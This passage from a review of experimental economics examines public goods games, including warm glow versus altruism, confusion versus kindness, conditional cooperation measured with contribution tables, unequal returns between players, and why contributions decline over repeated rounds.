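Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, reached the opposite conclusion with a design that separated the cost of giving from its benefit to others. They gave 32 students a sheet of ten decisions on how to divide 25 tokens between keeping and contributing. A kept token was always worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, so giving it cost 3 cents or 1 cent, and each other group member received between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. The students made all ten decisions before learning anything about anyone else's choices, so they could not respond to others or try to influence them. A die roll then determined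 which decision counted.

These are the average contributions out of 25 tokens. A dash marks a combination that Goeree and colleagues did not run.

| Group size | Cents to each other member per token | Giving costs 3 cents | Giving costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4 | – | 12.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 12 | – | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.9 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 10.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10.5 | 14.3 |

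Lowering the cost of giving a token from 3 cents to 1 raised contributions by 3.8 to 5.8 tokens, or 15% to 23% of the endowment. This change most closely matches having a higher valuation than one's groupmates, because only the giver's cost changes. Students also gave more when their tokens benefited others more, which neither pure self-interest nor pure warm glow predicts. In groups of four, raising the benefit to each of the other members from 2 cents to 6 increased contributions by 5.6 tokens at the high cost and 3.6 at the low cost.

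The students could compare all ten decisions side by side, and they changed 18% of their answers before handing them in. Comparing decisions this way may make people feel they should respond to each difference. In the one-time experiment by Struwe and colleagues, each participant saw only one return, and those shown a return twice as high did not contribute more. The sheet of decisions therefore shows that people care about costs and benefits when they can compare them, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they faced only one decision.

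That may also help explain the conflict over warm glow. Palfrey and Prisbrey's players received a new private value every round, but the benefit to others changed only between sequences, so players could more easily overlook it. Other experiments have not settled the matter. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) cites two with nonlinear payoffs, only one of which found evidence of altruism. In an experiment on charitable giving, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that warm glow was weak and altruism explained most of the giving.

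### How the noisy-choice model works

Only concern for others predicts that people will give more when their tokens do others more good. But both kindness and error predict that they will give more when giving costs less. To estimate how much each matters, Goeree and colleagues used a noisy-choice model, in which people usually but not always choose the option they value most. The chance of contributing x tokens is:

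P(x) = exp(U(x)/μ) / Σₖ exp(U(k)/μ), with k running from 0 to 25

U(x), the value to the player of contributing x, equals the player's own expected earnings plus α times the others' expected earnings, so α measures altruism. The noise parameter μ determines how strongly differences in value affect the player's choice. When μ is close to zero, the player almost always picks the best option. When it is very large, all 26 options are about equally likely and the average contribution is 12.5 tokens.

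The best estimates were 0.10 for α and 19 for μ, with payoffs in cents. The average student would therefore give up at most 10 cents to bring others a dollar. In the groups of four where each token paid every other member 2 cents, contributing a token at a cost of 3 cents lowers U by 2.4 cents, because the giver loses 3 cents and values the others' 6 cents at 0.6. Contributing everything is then worth 60 cents less than keeping everything, and is about 24 times less likely under the formula. At a cost of 1 cent, the difference is 10 cents, and contributing everything is only 1.7 times less likely.

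If α is set to zero, which removes any concern for others, and μ stays at 19, the formula predicts average contributions of 5.4 tokens at a cost of 3 cents and 9.6 tokens at a cost of 1 cent. That gap of 4.2 tokens is about as large as the gaps Goeree and colleagues observed. Noise alone could therefore produce most of what looks like greater generosity among players with a higher return.

But a large estimate of noise does not prove that people were confused, since μ also captures motives the model leaves out and differences between people that it doesn't allow for. When Goeree and colleagues estimated α separately for each student, they got values from −0.5 to 0.45. If giving cost less, some of these students would give and others still would not, which looks like noise when the model treats everyone as identical.

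Giving also depended on how the benefit was divided. When each token cost them 3 cents, students gave 7.7 tokens if each token brought one person 6 cents, but 4.9 if it brought three people 2 cents each. The simple model predicts 6.4 in both cases. Goeree and colleagues made closer predictions with a version that assumes people care less about further gains to those who already earn more.

### How much cooperation is confusion?

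Researchers use the noisy-choice model to infer mistakes from the pattern of choices. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, instead tried to remove every reason to be kind and measure the contributions that remained. He had 120 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with a marginal return of 0.50 and new groupmates each round. Some received their earnings as usual. Others were paid by the rank of their earnings within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Under rank payment, a contribution cannot raise the group's total income, and the best choice is still to give nothing. A third set of students saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

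| Payment | Sees own rank | Average share of tokens given | Decisions with some contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | No | 44% | 72% |
| Own earnings | Yes | 23% | 57% |
| Rank | Yes | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni classified all contributions under rank payment as confusion. These equalled about a third of the cooperative decisions in the ordinary game. He attributed 43% to kindness, based on the difference between the two conditions in which players saw their rank. The remaining 23% could be either, so he described cooperation as about half kindness and half confusion. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in round 1 and 14% in round 10.

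The even split between confusion and kindness comes from counting decisions. Measured in tokens, each accounts for 20% to 30% of contributions, and about half of contributions disappear when players merely see their rank. Seeing their rank might clear up players' confusion or make them competitive, and the experiment cannot determine which. Paying players by rank is also more complicated, which could add confusion. Under this payment scheme, selfless players are counted as confused, such as a student who gave everything in later rounds to "give others a chance".

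Computer partners make it easier to separate kindness from confusion, because no other person benefits from a subject's contribution. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) used computer partners and also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion. They found that falling confusion explained the whole decline in contributions over the rounds, whereas Andreoni had attributed much of it to frustrated attempts at kindness.

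*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same behavioural types among people who played with computers as among people who played with humans, including players who appeared to match others' contributions out of fairness. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of participants matched computers' contributions both in this experiment and in an earlier one by Ferraro and Vossler, even though all had answered control questions. The matchers were also more likely than the free-riders to misunderstand the game.

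In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied whether players could see their own payoffs and whether they could see others' contributions. Showing players their own payoffs caused the largest decline in giving, and more than half of the participants said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. The confusion hypothesis is strongest here because it explains why people give to machines and why they stop, and it fits what many of them say about their motives.

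Other researchers think that attributing cooperation to confusion goes too far. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and found that simple learning could not produce the usual decline in contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants then contributed significantly more with human partners than with computers. By the researchers' own test, at most 4% still misunderstood the game.

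Two replies appeared in the summer of 2024. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment got an older comprehension question wrong. The question was whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that participants still gave substantial amounts to the computers.

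Wang, Li and colleagues suggested that social norms might explain the giving to computers. Replies to this critique and to one by Strømland and colleagues appeared that same year. The reply to Strømland and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

The difference between human and computer partners is good evidence of real social motives, since mistakes about the payoffs should affect both. But it doesn't show that confusion is negligible. The same experiment produced estimates of 4% and 74%, so measured confusion depends heavily on the question. In the one-time experiment by Struwe and colleagues, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but people who misunderstand a game often don't know it.

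### What it takes to credit valuation

No experiment described so far has used computer partners to test a gap in contributions between high-valuation and low-valuation players. Suppose high-valuation players gave 60% of their tokens and low-valuation players 30% with human partners, but 40% and 20% with computers. Two-thirds of the gap would then remain when no other person could benefit from the contributions, and only the other 10 percentage points would be evidence that a higher return leads people to do more for others. The comparison needs to be made at both returns, because players lose less money by contributing mistakenly when the return is higher and may be slower to correct the mistake.

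Experimenters should also assign returns at random. They should include some decisions in which giving is profitable, so that mistakes can lower contributions as well as raise them. Before players choose, experimenters should ask them how much they expect the others to give. If high-valuation players give more only because they expect others to give more, telling them that their groupmates have a low return could remove the gap in contributions.

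## Measuring how far players match one another

Researchers can deal with players' expectations by asking what they expect from others, or by removing the need to guess. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had players decide in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. This is the standard way to measure conditional cooperation. Economists call it the strategy method because each player submits a complete plan instead of a single choice.

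### The contribution table

The first players were 44 students in Zurich. They played only once, in groups of four, each with 20 tokens and a marginal return of 0.4. All had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs.

Each player first chose how many tokens to give without knowing what anyone else would give. This unconditional contribution is the usual decision in a public goods game. Players then saw a table with 21 rows, one for each average the other three members might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row, they wrote how many tokens they would give in that case. When everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three gave their unconditional amounts.

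Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the fourth player gives the amount he or she wrote in the row for 6. If that is 5, the project receives 23 tokens and the fourth player earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. A player's table has a one in four chance of counting, and the unconditional choice counts otherwise, so players have a reason to take both tasks seriously. They also can't know in advance which row of the table will matter.

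A player who gives nothing in the ordinary decision may be selfish, or may be willing to match others but expect them to give nothing. The table distinguishes the two because each row fixes what the others give on average, so the player doesn't have to guess. A selfish player writes 0 in all 21 rows, while a player willing to match others writes higher numbers in the rows where the others give more. Those higher numbers can't be an attempt to encourage others to give later, because there are no later rounds.

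But players see only the others' average, not who gave how much, and their answers don't reveal why they match.

### How many people match

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr sorted the tables by shape. Half the players were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 30% were free-riders, who wrote 0 in every row. Six players had "hump-shaped" tables. They roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

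Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators wrote exactly the others' average in every row, and only 11.9% of the 22 players' entries were higher than that average. Most gave somewhat less than the others, and the researchers suggested that this shortfall could lower contributions when people play repeatedly.

Replications have supported these findings well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications containing more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

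The table below compares the Zurich experiment with two later ones that used the same group size, endowment and return. One is the Konstanz experiment on unequal returns, described below. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy ran the other in Norwich and reported it in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2022).

| Place | Players | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
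|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Konstanz | 228 | 63% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Norwich | 148 | 53% | 22% | 0% | 25% |

The label "conditional cooperator" applies to anyone whose contributions reliably rise with the others' average, whether they add one token for each token the others add or one for every four. Fallucchi and colleagues therefore distinguish strong conditional cooperators, who match the others almost one for one, from weak ones, who give about half as much as the others. They report that an earlier analysis of 551 players classed 38.8% as strong. In Norwich the share was 27.0%, under a slightly different sorting rule. The 551 players had filled in 397 different tables, and the only ones that more than a few people shared were zero throughout and exact matching.

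### Tables for players with unequal returns

Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013), in *Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods*, used the method to test whether unequal returns make people less willing to match. Their 228 participants in Konstanz made decisions for groups of four where either everyone had a return of 0.4, or two members had 0.5 and two had 0.3. The returns sum to 1.6 in both cases, so the mixed group gains as much from each token as the uniform one.

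Everyone made unconditional choices and filled in tables for both kinds of group. For the mixed group, they answered once as a high-valuation player and once as a low-valuation player, and a die roll later determined which answer counted. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's choices across all these situations. In a further version, players knew that two members would have the high return and two the low return, but not which one they would have. Nobody learned any results until the end.

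These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens. The conditional figures are averages over all 21 rows of the table.

| | Uniform group, 0.4 | Mixed group, 0.5 | Mixed group, 0.3 | Average of 0.5 and 0.3 | Mixed group, own return unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 8.36 | 8.59 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 6.29 |
| Conditional, all players | 5.81 | 6.31 | 5.10 | 5.70 | 5.45 |
| Conditional, conditional cooperators only | 7.96 | 8.00 | 6.54 | 7.27 | 7.17 |

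People gave more in the high position than in the low one in both tasks. High-valuation players would also withdraw if others stopped giving. According to the researchers' fitted lines, when the others' average contribution falls from 10 tokens to 0, a high-valuation player's contribution falls from 6.3 to 0.9 and a low-valuation player's from 5.1 to 0.5. This is the most direct evidence so far for that part of the common summary, although it comes from a single hypothetical plan, not from players reacting to real free-riders.

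Unconditional giving was about a fifth lower in mixed groups than in uniform ones. The whole fall came from the low position, since giving in the high position rose slightly. Conditional giving was only 2% lower, which is not statistically significant. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier conclude that people are about as willing to match others as in uniform groups, and that unequal returns reduce giving mainly by making people pessimistic about what others will give. They think this pessimism arises because players are unsure which standard of fairness the others will follow.

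The results do not show poisoning of the well. High-valuation players gave only slightly more than people with a return of 0.4 in uniform groups, so being in a mixed group may have cancelled part of the effect of their higher return. Testing this would have required a uniform group in which everyone had a return of 0.5.

### Is pessimism the cause?

The researchers infer pessimism from the difference between the two tasks and report no direct measure of what players expected. Their results suggest that expectations are only part of the explanation.

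In the uniform group's tables, people gave on average 0.52 tokens more for each additional token that each groupmate gave. If their willingness to match stayed the same, they would have had to expect each groupmate to give about 3.3 fewer tokens for their own giving to fall by 1.73 tokens, from 8.36 to 6.63. The others actually gave only 1.73 tokens less. Players may have expected the larger drop, but nobody checked whether they did.

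Expectations also don't explain why people gave so much less in the low position. A low-valuation player has two high-valuation groupmates, one more than a high-valuation player has. Someone who thinks that high-valuation players give more should therefore expect more from the others when in the low position, and give more. But unconditional contributions were 3.92 tokens lower in the low position, compared with a gap of only 1.21 tokens in the tables. Perhaps people making an unconditional choice think mostly about what someone in their position should give, while the table draws their attention to the others' average.

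There is good evidence that unequal returns hardly change the average answer in the table. Conditional cooperators, however, were somewhat less willing to match others in mixed groups, where their conditional giving was about 9% lower. Pessimism is a plausible reason for the fall in unconditional giving, but this has not been tested.

### What equal earnings would require

One reason to match others is a dislike of unequal earnings, or inequity aversion. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier derive predictions from the best-known model of it, which Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. In a group of four, player i's satisfaction is:

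U_i = y_i − (a/3) Σ max(y_j − y_i, 0) − (b/3) Σ max(y_i − y_j, 0)

y stands for earnings, and the sums run over the other three members. The weight a measures how much the player dislikes earning less than others, and b measures how much the player dislikes earning more. The model assumes that a is at least as large as b and that b is less than 1.

In a uniform group with a return of 0.4, a player who has given less than the others earns more than they do. Giving one more token costs this player 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.4, so the player's lead shrinks by a full token. That is worthwhile if b, the player's dislike of being ahead, is above 0.6. Such a player keeps adding tokens until earnings are equal, which means matching the others' contributions exactly. A player with a smaller b gives nothing.

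In a mixed group, equal contributions no longer produce equal earnings. Let h be what each player with a return of 0.5 gives and l what each player with a return of 0.3 gives, so that the project receives 2h + 2l. Earnings are equal when:

20 − h + 0.5(2h + 2l) = 20 − l + 0.3(2h + 2l)

This simplifies to 0.6h = 1.4l, so h is 7/3 of l. For example, if the high-valuation players give 14 tokens each and the low-valuation players give 6 each, the project receives 40 tokens and everyone earns 26. Equal earnings also limit the size of the project. When the high-valuation players give all 20 of their tokens, the low-valuation players give about 8.6 each, so the project gets at most about 57 of the group's 80 tokens.

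The actual differences were much smaller than equal earnings would require. In their unconditional choices, people gave 1.8 times as much in the high position as in the low one, not 2.3 times. The contribution tables were even further from the prediction. The ratio of 7/3 implies that a high-valuation player gives about 62% more than the average of the other three, and a low-valuation player about 47% less. Someone who followed this rule, up to the limit of 20 tokens, would average about 13.6 tokens over the 21 rows in the high position and 5.3 in the low one. Conditional cooperators averaged 8.0 and 6.5, so they adjusted in the predicted direction but only by a small part of the predicted amount.

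The model predicts less accurately when players don't know their own return. It predicts that they will give at most 35% of the others' average, because accidentally giving too much in the low position is worse than giving too little in the high one. But conditional cooperators gave 7.17 tokens over rows in which the others averaged 10.

### Conditional cooperators react differently

The average change was small even though some players changed their tables a lot. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier used a statistical procedure to group the 144 conditional cooperators by how their tables changed between the uniform group and the mixed one.

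They interpret most of the groups by whose earnings a player compares with their own. A player who dislikes inequality but compares only with the member who has the same return will match the average as before. One who compares only with the two members who have the other return should give a third of the average when their own return is low and twice the average when it is high.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Change in tokens at a return of 0.3 | Change in tokens at a return of 0.5 | Suggested interpretation |
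|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | +0.06 | +0.01 | Compares with the member who has the same return |
| 17.4% | −1.60 | +0.59 | Compares with everyone, or with those who have the other return |
| 12.5% | −5.39 | +0.76 | Compares with high-valuation players |
| 14.6% | +0.77 | +1.75 | Compares with low-valuation players |
| 16.7% | −4.95 | −4.70 | Dislikes mixed groups |
| 6.9% | +3.39 | +5.28 | Likes mixed groups |

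About a sixth of conditional cooperators would cut their giving sharply in a mixed group even if they gained most from the project. Another eighth would do so only if they gained least. Predictions of a mixed group's behaviour from the average table will therefore be wrong if the group includes several such people.

The reasons for the differences between players are much less certain than the differences themselves. A player who doesn't react may care about matching contributions and never think about earnings. Some of the changes may also be noise, because players filled in the uniform table only once, so there is no measure of how much their answers vary when nothing has changed.

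The tables also leave out how the others' contributions were distributed. Players saw only the average, so a high-valuation player could not tell whether it came from three equal contributions or from one generous member and two free-riders. The researchers cite work by Cheung and by Wolff in which players saw individual contributions and gave less when the others' contributions were more unequal. In a real mixed group where members can see who gives what, matching could therefore be weaker than in Konstanz.

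### Are the types stable?

A player's type is little help in predicting future behaviour if it changes from one week to the next. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, gave the same people the same table three times over five months, with 72 participants in the first two waves and 68 in the third. They classified each participant as a conditional cooperator, a free-rider or other.

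The mix of types hardly changed across the three waves. Conditional cooperators made up 56% to 60% of the group each time, and free-riders 19% to 25%. Individuals were less consistent. About two-thirds kept their type from one wave to the next, and half had the same type in all three, compared with about 22% if types had been drawn at random in the observed proportions. Free-riders were surprisingly changeable at first. More than half had a different type in the second wave, and most of those had become conditional cooperators.

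People who scored high on agreeableness in the first wave were also more likely to be conditional cooperators, and less likely to be free-riders, in all three waves.

Players' types were less stable in other experiments. Volk and colleagues describe one by Muller and colleagues (2008) in which only 37% of players kept their type through five games in a single session. In another, by Brosig and colleagues (2007), people played a prisoner's dilemma three times at monthly intervals. Only 43% responded the same way each time, and all of them were selfish. An experimenter can therefore expect roughly the same mix of types in a new group of similar people, but cannot assume that a person who matched in one session will match in the next.

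Stability also can't show that people match because they want to, because someone who misunderstands the game in January may misunderstand it the same way in June.

### Does the table itself prompt matching?

In filling out the table, players answer the same question 21 times with only one number changed. They may conclude that the number is supposed to matter, or use it as a guide because they don't know what else to write. This is a serious concern because about half of players match contributions even when computers make them.

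Researchers in Prague tested it by giving 191 students four tables that looked alike, in a game with 10 tokens and a return of 0.75. In the usual version, the numbers in the table were the average of the groupmates' choices, and students gave 0.49 tokens more for each additional token in that average. The response was the same when the groupmates' contributions came from the choices of people outside the group, and it was 0.44 when a computer drew them at random. In the last version, the numbers were random and unrelated to what anyone gave, but students still gave 0.32 tokens more for each additional unit, and 41% of them counted as conditional cooperators.

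About two-thirds of the apparent matching therefore remained when there was nothing to match. In a follow-up that showed different tables to different people, the share was similar, at 59%, but it fell to 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions.

In Konstanz, a high-valuation player's contribution fell by about 5 tokens when the others' average dropped from 10 to 0. If the table prompted as much matching there as in Prague, the real response would be only 2 or 3 tokens. People who copy the number in each row will also do so whether or not returns are equal, so the Konstanz tables for uniform and mixed groups would look alike even if unequal returns had reduced people's real willingness to match.

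### Matching under other incentives

To separate confusion from a real wish to match others' contributions, Fallucchi and colleagues reasoned that a player who matches blindly should keep doing so even when it is plainly a bad idea. Their 148 players filled in tables for the usual linear game and for three others in which the first few tokens were worth less to keep than to contribute. In one of those three, a selfish player does best by giving 7 of the 20 tokens, whatever the others do. Giving fewer than 7 leaves everyone worse off, including the player who holds back. In the other two, the best amount for a selfish player rises or falls with the others' average contribution.

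The typical strong conditional cooperator from the linear game gave 7 tokens, the selfish amount, when the others gave less than that, and matched them almost exactly when they gave more. Someone who matched mechanically would have given 3 tokens when the others gave 3. Only four players in the sample systematically made choices that left everyone worse off in all three new games.

Confusion doesn't easily explain this pattern. Inequity aversion doesn't explain it well either, since a player would have to dislike inequality far more than people usually do in experiments to match contributions above 7 tokens. Fallucchi and colleagues think that strong conditional cooperators follow a social norm of contributing as much as others do, and stop following it when doing so would help nobody.

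The Norwich and Prague results are compatible. Players in Norwich saw what each token was worth in the project and if they kept it, which probably prevented many mistakes. Their unconditional giving in the linear game was 4.3 tokens, much lower than in earlier experiments with the same payoffs. A player who can see that giving fewer than 7 tokens is wasteful may still take the number in the row as a hint about how much more to give. The experiment rules out blind copying by most strong matchers, but not this milder prompting.

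In two of the three new games, the tables of weak conditional cooperators were not clearly different from those of people who maximised their own earnings. The 27% of Norwich players who matched strongly are therefore a better guide to how many people care about matching than the 53% who met the usual definition. These players all had the same return as their groupmates, so it is unknown whether they would follow the same norm in a group where some members gain much more than others.

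## Tracking contributions over repeated rounds

In a contribution table, players write down what they would do if others gave less, whereas in a repeated game they see what others gave and decide whether to keep giving. High-valuation players usually give less as the rounds pass, as does nearly everyone else. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected data from 237 standard public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49% of their tokens at first, and the share then fell by about 2.4 percentage points per round.

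The usual explanation for the high-valuation players' part of this decline is that other people free-ride, but learning or the approaching end of the game could also cause it.

### What each explanation predicts

If players cut back because others give little, the decline reinforces itself. People who hoped to match generous groupmates find that some gave less, so they reduce their own contributions, and everyone sees lower contributions in the next round. If players are learning, other people's behaviour matters much less. Someone who misjudged the payoffs at first gradually notices that keeping tokens earns more. The approaching end of the game matters to selfish players who give early on to keep their groupmates giving, and who stop when few rounds remain in which anyone could respond.

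An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing players' groupmates every round and by surprising players with a second game after the first ends.

| Explanation | If groupmates change every round | After a surprise restart |
|---|---|---|
| Players withdraw because others give little | Contributions still fall | They rise if players think others will try again |
| Players learn that giving loses money | Contributions still fall | They stay low |
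| Players stop giving as the end approaches | Contributions are low from the start | They rise in groups that stay together |

### New groupmates and second starts

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, used both methods. His players were in groups of five with 50 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.50. Thirty of them kept the same groupmates for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled the other forty after every round. These are the average contributions in tokens:

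| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same groupmates | 24.1 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| New groupmates each round | 25.4 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 20.7 |

Players in the reshuffled groups had almost no reason to give strategically, but they gave more than those in the stable groups in every round, and their contributions still fell by half. The approaching end of the game therefore can't be the main cause of the decline. Andreoni also cites experiments in which contributions fell even though players did not know how many rounds there would be. But the end seems to matter in the last round. Between rounds 9 and 10, contributions fell by 7.9 tokens in the stable groups and by only 1.8 in the reshuffled ones.

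After the tenth round in the second of his two sessions, Andreoni unexpectedly announced ten more. Players in stable groups went back to giving almost exactly what they had given in round 1, and their contributions stayed close to their earlier path until he ran out of money and stopped after three extra rounds. Contributions by reshuffled players rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 by the third extra round. If players had stopped giving simply because they learned that it loses money, they would not have started again.

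Only three stable groups went through this restart, so Croson's (1996) replication in *Partners and strangers revisited* is important. Croson found the opposite difference in the first ten rounds, with stable groups giving more, but the restart again had a much larger effect on stable groups. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists thirteen comparisons of the two arrangements. Stable groups gave more in five, reshuffled groups in four, and the two did not differ in the other four. The restart effect is therefore a more dependable finding than any difference in the level of giving.

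It is harder to say why people start contributing again. Players who stay together may want to give their groupmates a second chance, but with ten new rounds ahead, a selfish player could also profit from investing in cooperation. *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (Burton-Chellew, 2022) found that the effect also occurs when the groupmates are computers programmed to replicate human decisions, and attributes it to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. So the restart effect shows that simple, permanent learning cannot fully explain the earlier decline in contributions, but it does not show that players had stopped giving because they resented free-riders.

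### Predicting the decline from preferences and beliefs

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested the reciprocal explanation more directly. They measured how far each person was willing to match others' contributions, then checked whether this predicted what that person contributed over ten rounds.

The 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Each student filled in a contribution table and also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groupmates every round. Half the sessions began with the table and the others with the rounds, and the order had no detectable effect on the tables. In each round, students also guessed their three groupmates' average contribution and earned a little extra if they were close.

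The researchers could therefore predict each student's contribution in every round by looking up the student's guess in the table. If a student expected the others to give 8 tokens and had written 5 in the row for 8, the predicted contribution was 5.

The students' expectations changed gradually. The best estimate was:

belief this round = 0.415 × others' average last round + 0.569 × own belief last round + 0.118

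Someone who expected others to contribute 8 tokens and saw them contribute 5 would expect about 6.7 in the next round. The two main weights, on the earlier expectation and on the observed contribution, add up to almost 1, so people become more pessimistic only when others give less than expected.

Contributions depended on both the table and the belief. Leaving out the tenth of students whose tables fitted none of the usual types, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated:

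contribution = 0.443 × predicted contribution + 0.545 × belief − 0.318

The student who expects 8 and wrote 5 would give about 6.3 by this formula, which is more than the table predicts but less than the student expects from others. When most people give a little less than they expect from others, the average comes out below expectations, so people lower their expectations and contribute less in the next round. The fitted trend falls from 7.7 tokens in the first round to about 2 in the tenth.

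Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When every simulated player contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens under either of two rules for forming beliefs. When players followed their actual tables and the estimated formulas, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. They fell too fast when simulated players expected others to repeat their last contribution, so slow updating of beliefs seems to slow the decline.

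Free-riders had surprisingly little effect on the decline in contributions. The researchers replaced every player's table with the same average one, in which a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others give on average. Contributions fell about as fast, except that they levelled off in the last rounds while the real ones kept falling. A group can therefore lose most of its cooperation without any free-riders, as long as each player responds to the others' average contribution by giving somewhat less.

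This is good evidence that partial matching is enough to produce the decline, but weaker evidence that it is the only cause. The weights in the simulation came from the same ten rounds that it reproduced, so some of the close fit is unsurprising. The weights also changed, with the belief counting for more than the table in the first five rounds (0.582 against 0.385) and the table counting for more in the last five (0.614 against 0.376). Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students may at first have given extra to encourage others, even though their groupmates changed. Students who were slowly learning what giving cost them would have behaved the same way. And since some people fill in rising tables out of confusion, a table can predict a person's behaviour well without showing why they match.

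### A constructed example with two givers

All of the Zurich students had the same return. Suppose instead, as a made-up example, that two of four players have a high valuation, which gives them a stronger interest of their own in giving. Each gives 2 tokens because of that valuation, plus 0.8 times the average contribution of the other three players. The two low-valuation players give nothing.

The two givers each contribute 10 tokens in the first round, as they would if they expected the others to give an average of 10. Each then sees that one groupmate gave 10 and two gave nothing, an average of 3.33. In the next round each gives 2 + 0.8 × 3.33 = 4.67 tokens, and in the round after that 3.24. Their contributions approach 2.73, the solution to x = 2 + 0.8x/3.

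If the givers revise their beliefs more slowly, putting a weight of 0.4 on what they just saw and 0.6 on what they believed before, they end up in the same place but take longer:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Givers expect others to repeat their last contribution | 10 | 4.67 | 3.24 | 2.87 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| Givers revise beliefs slowly | 10 | 7.87 | 6.36 | 5.29 | 4.54 | 3.05 |

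The higher valuation keeps the givers' contributions above zero, but at less than a seventh of their endowment. Without the fixed 2 tokens, their contributions would fall towards zero. If the fixed amount were 4 tokens, they would settle at 5.45. The free-riders cause the whole decline in this example, because four players who all followed the givers' rule would go on giving 10 tokens each indefinitely.

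The starting point affects only the early rounds. In the example, givers who began at 5 tokens would still end up at 2.73. This matters because unequal returns seem to make people start lower. Banerjee found that unequal returns reduce unconditional contributions, as did Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier in Konstanz.

Two fixed tokens are probably too many, because the line that the Konstanz researchers fitted for the high-valuation position starts at only 0.9 tokens when the others give nothing. If two players followed that line and two followed the line for the low-valuation position, the high-valuation players would settle at about 1.6 tokens and the low-valuation players at about 1.2. On these figures, a higher valuation raises contributions somewhat at every stage but does not stop the group's contributions from declining.

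### What happened in groups with unequal returns

Actual contributions in one set of mixed groups stayed much higher than that. In the version of Reuben and Riedl's experiment without punishment, seven groups whose members had returns of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50 played ten rounds together. The table shows their average contributions out of 20 tokens, with the figures for the first five rounds calculated from the other two columns.

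| | All ten rounds | First five | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-valuation players | 9.87 | 11.97 | 7.77 |
| Low-valuation players | 8.63 | 10.55 | 6.71 |
| Uniform groups, return of 0.50 | 4.21 | 6.19 | 2.23 |

Over all ten rounds, high-valuation players gave slightly more than their groupmates, but the difference was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051). In the last five rounds, the two types' contributions did not differ significantly. But the experiment had only seven high-valuation players, and their contributions varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

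Both types cut their contributions by a little over a third between the first half and the second. In the last five rounds, high-valuation members of the groups with unequal returns were still giving 39% of their tokens, and low-valuation members 34%. Reuben and Riedl describe the outcome across all their unpunished groups as almost full free-riding, which is an overstatement for these groups. The low-valuation players gave twice as much as people with the same return in uniform groups. This looks like the opposite of poisoning of the well, though the mixed groups also gained more from each token, and there were only seven groups of each kind.

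The parallel decline could mean that high-valuation players withdraw when others do, but it could equally mean that low-valuation players were reacting to the high-valuation player, or that all three players were learning or anticipating the end of the game.

### Do high-valuation players learn more slowly?

The learning explanation makes a prediction that could help here. Burton-Chellew and West argue that it is harder to notice the cost of giving when most of a player's earnings depend on what others do. They measure a player's influence over his or her own earnings as:

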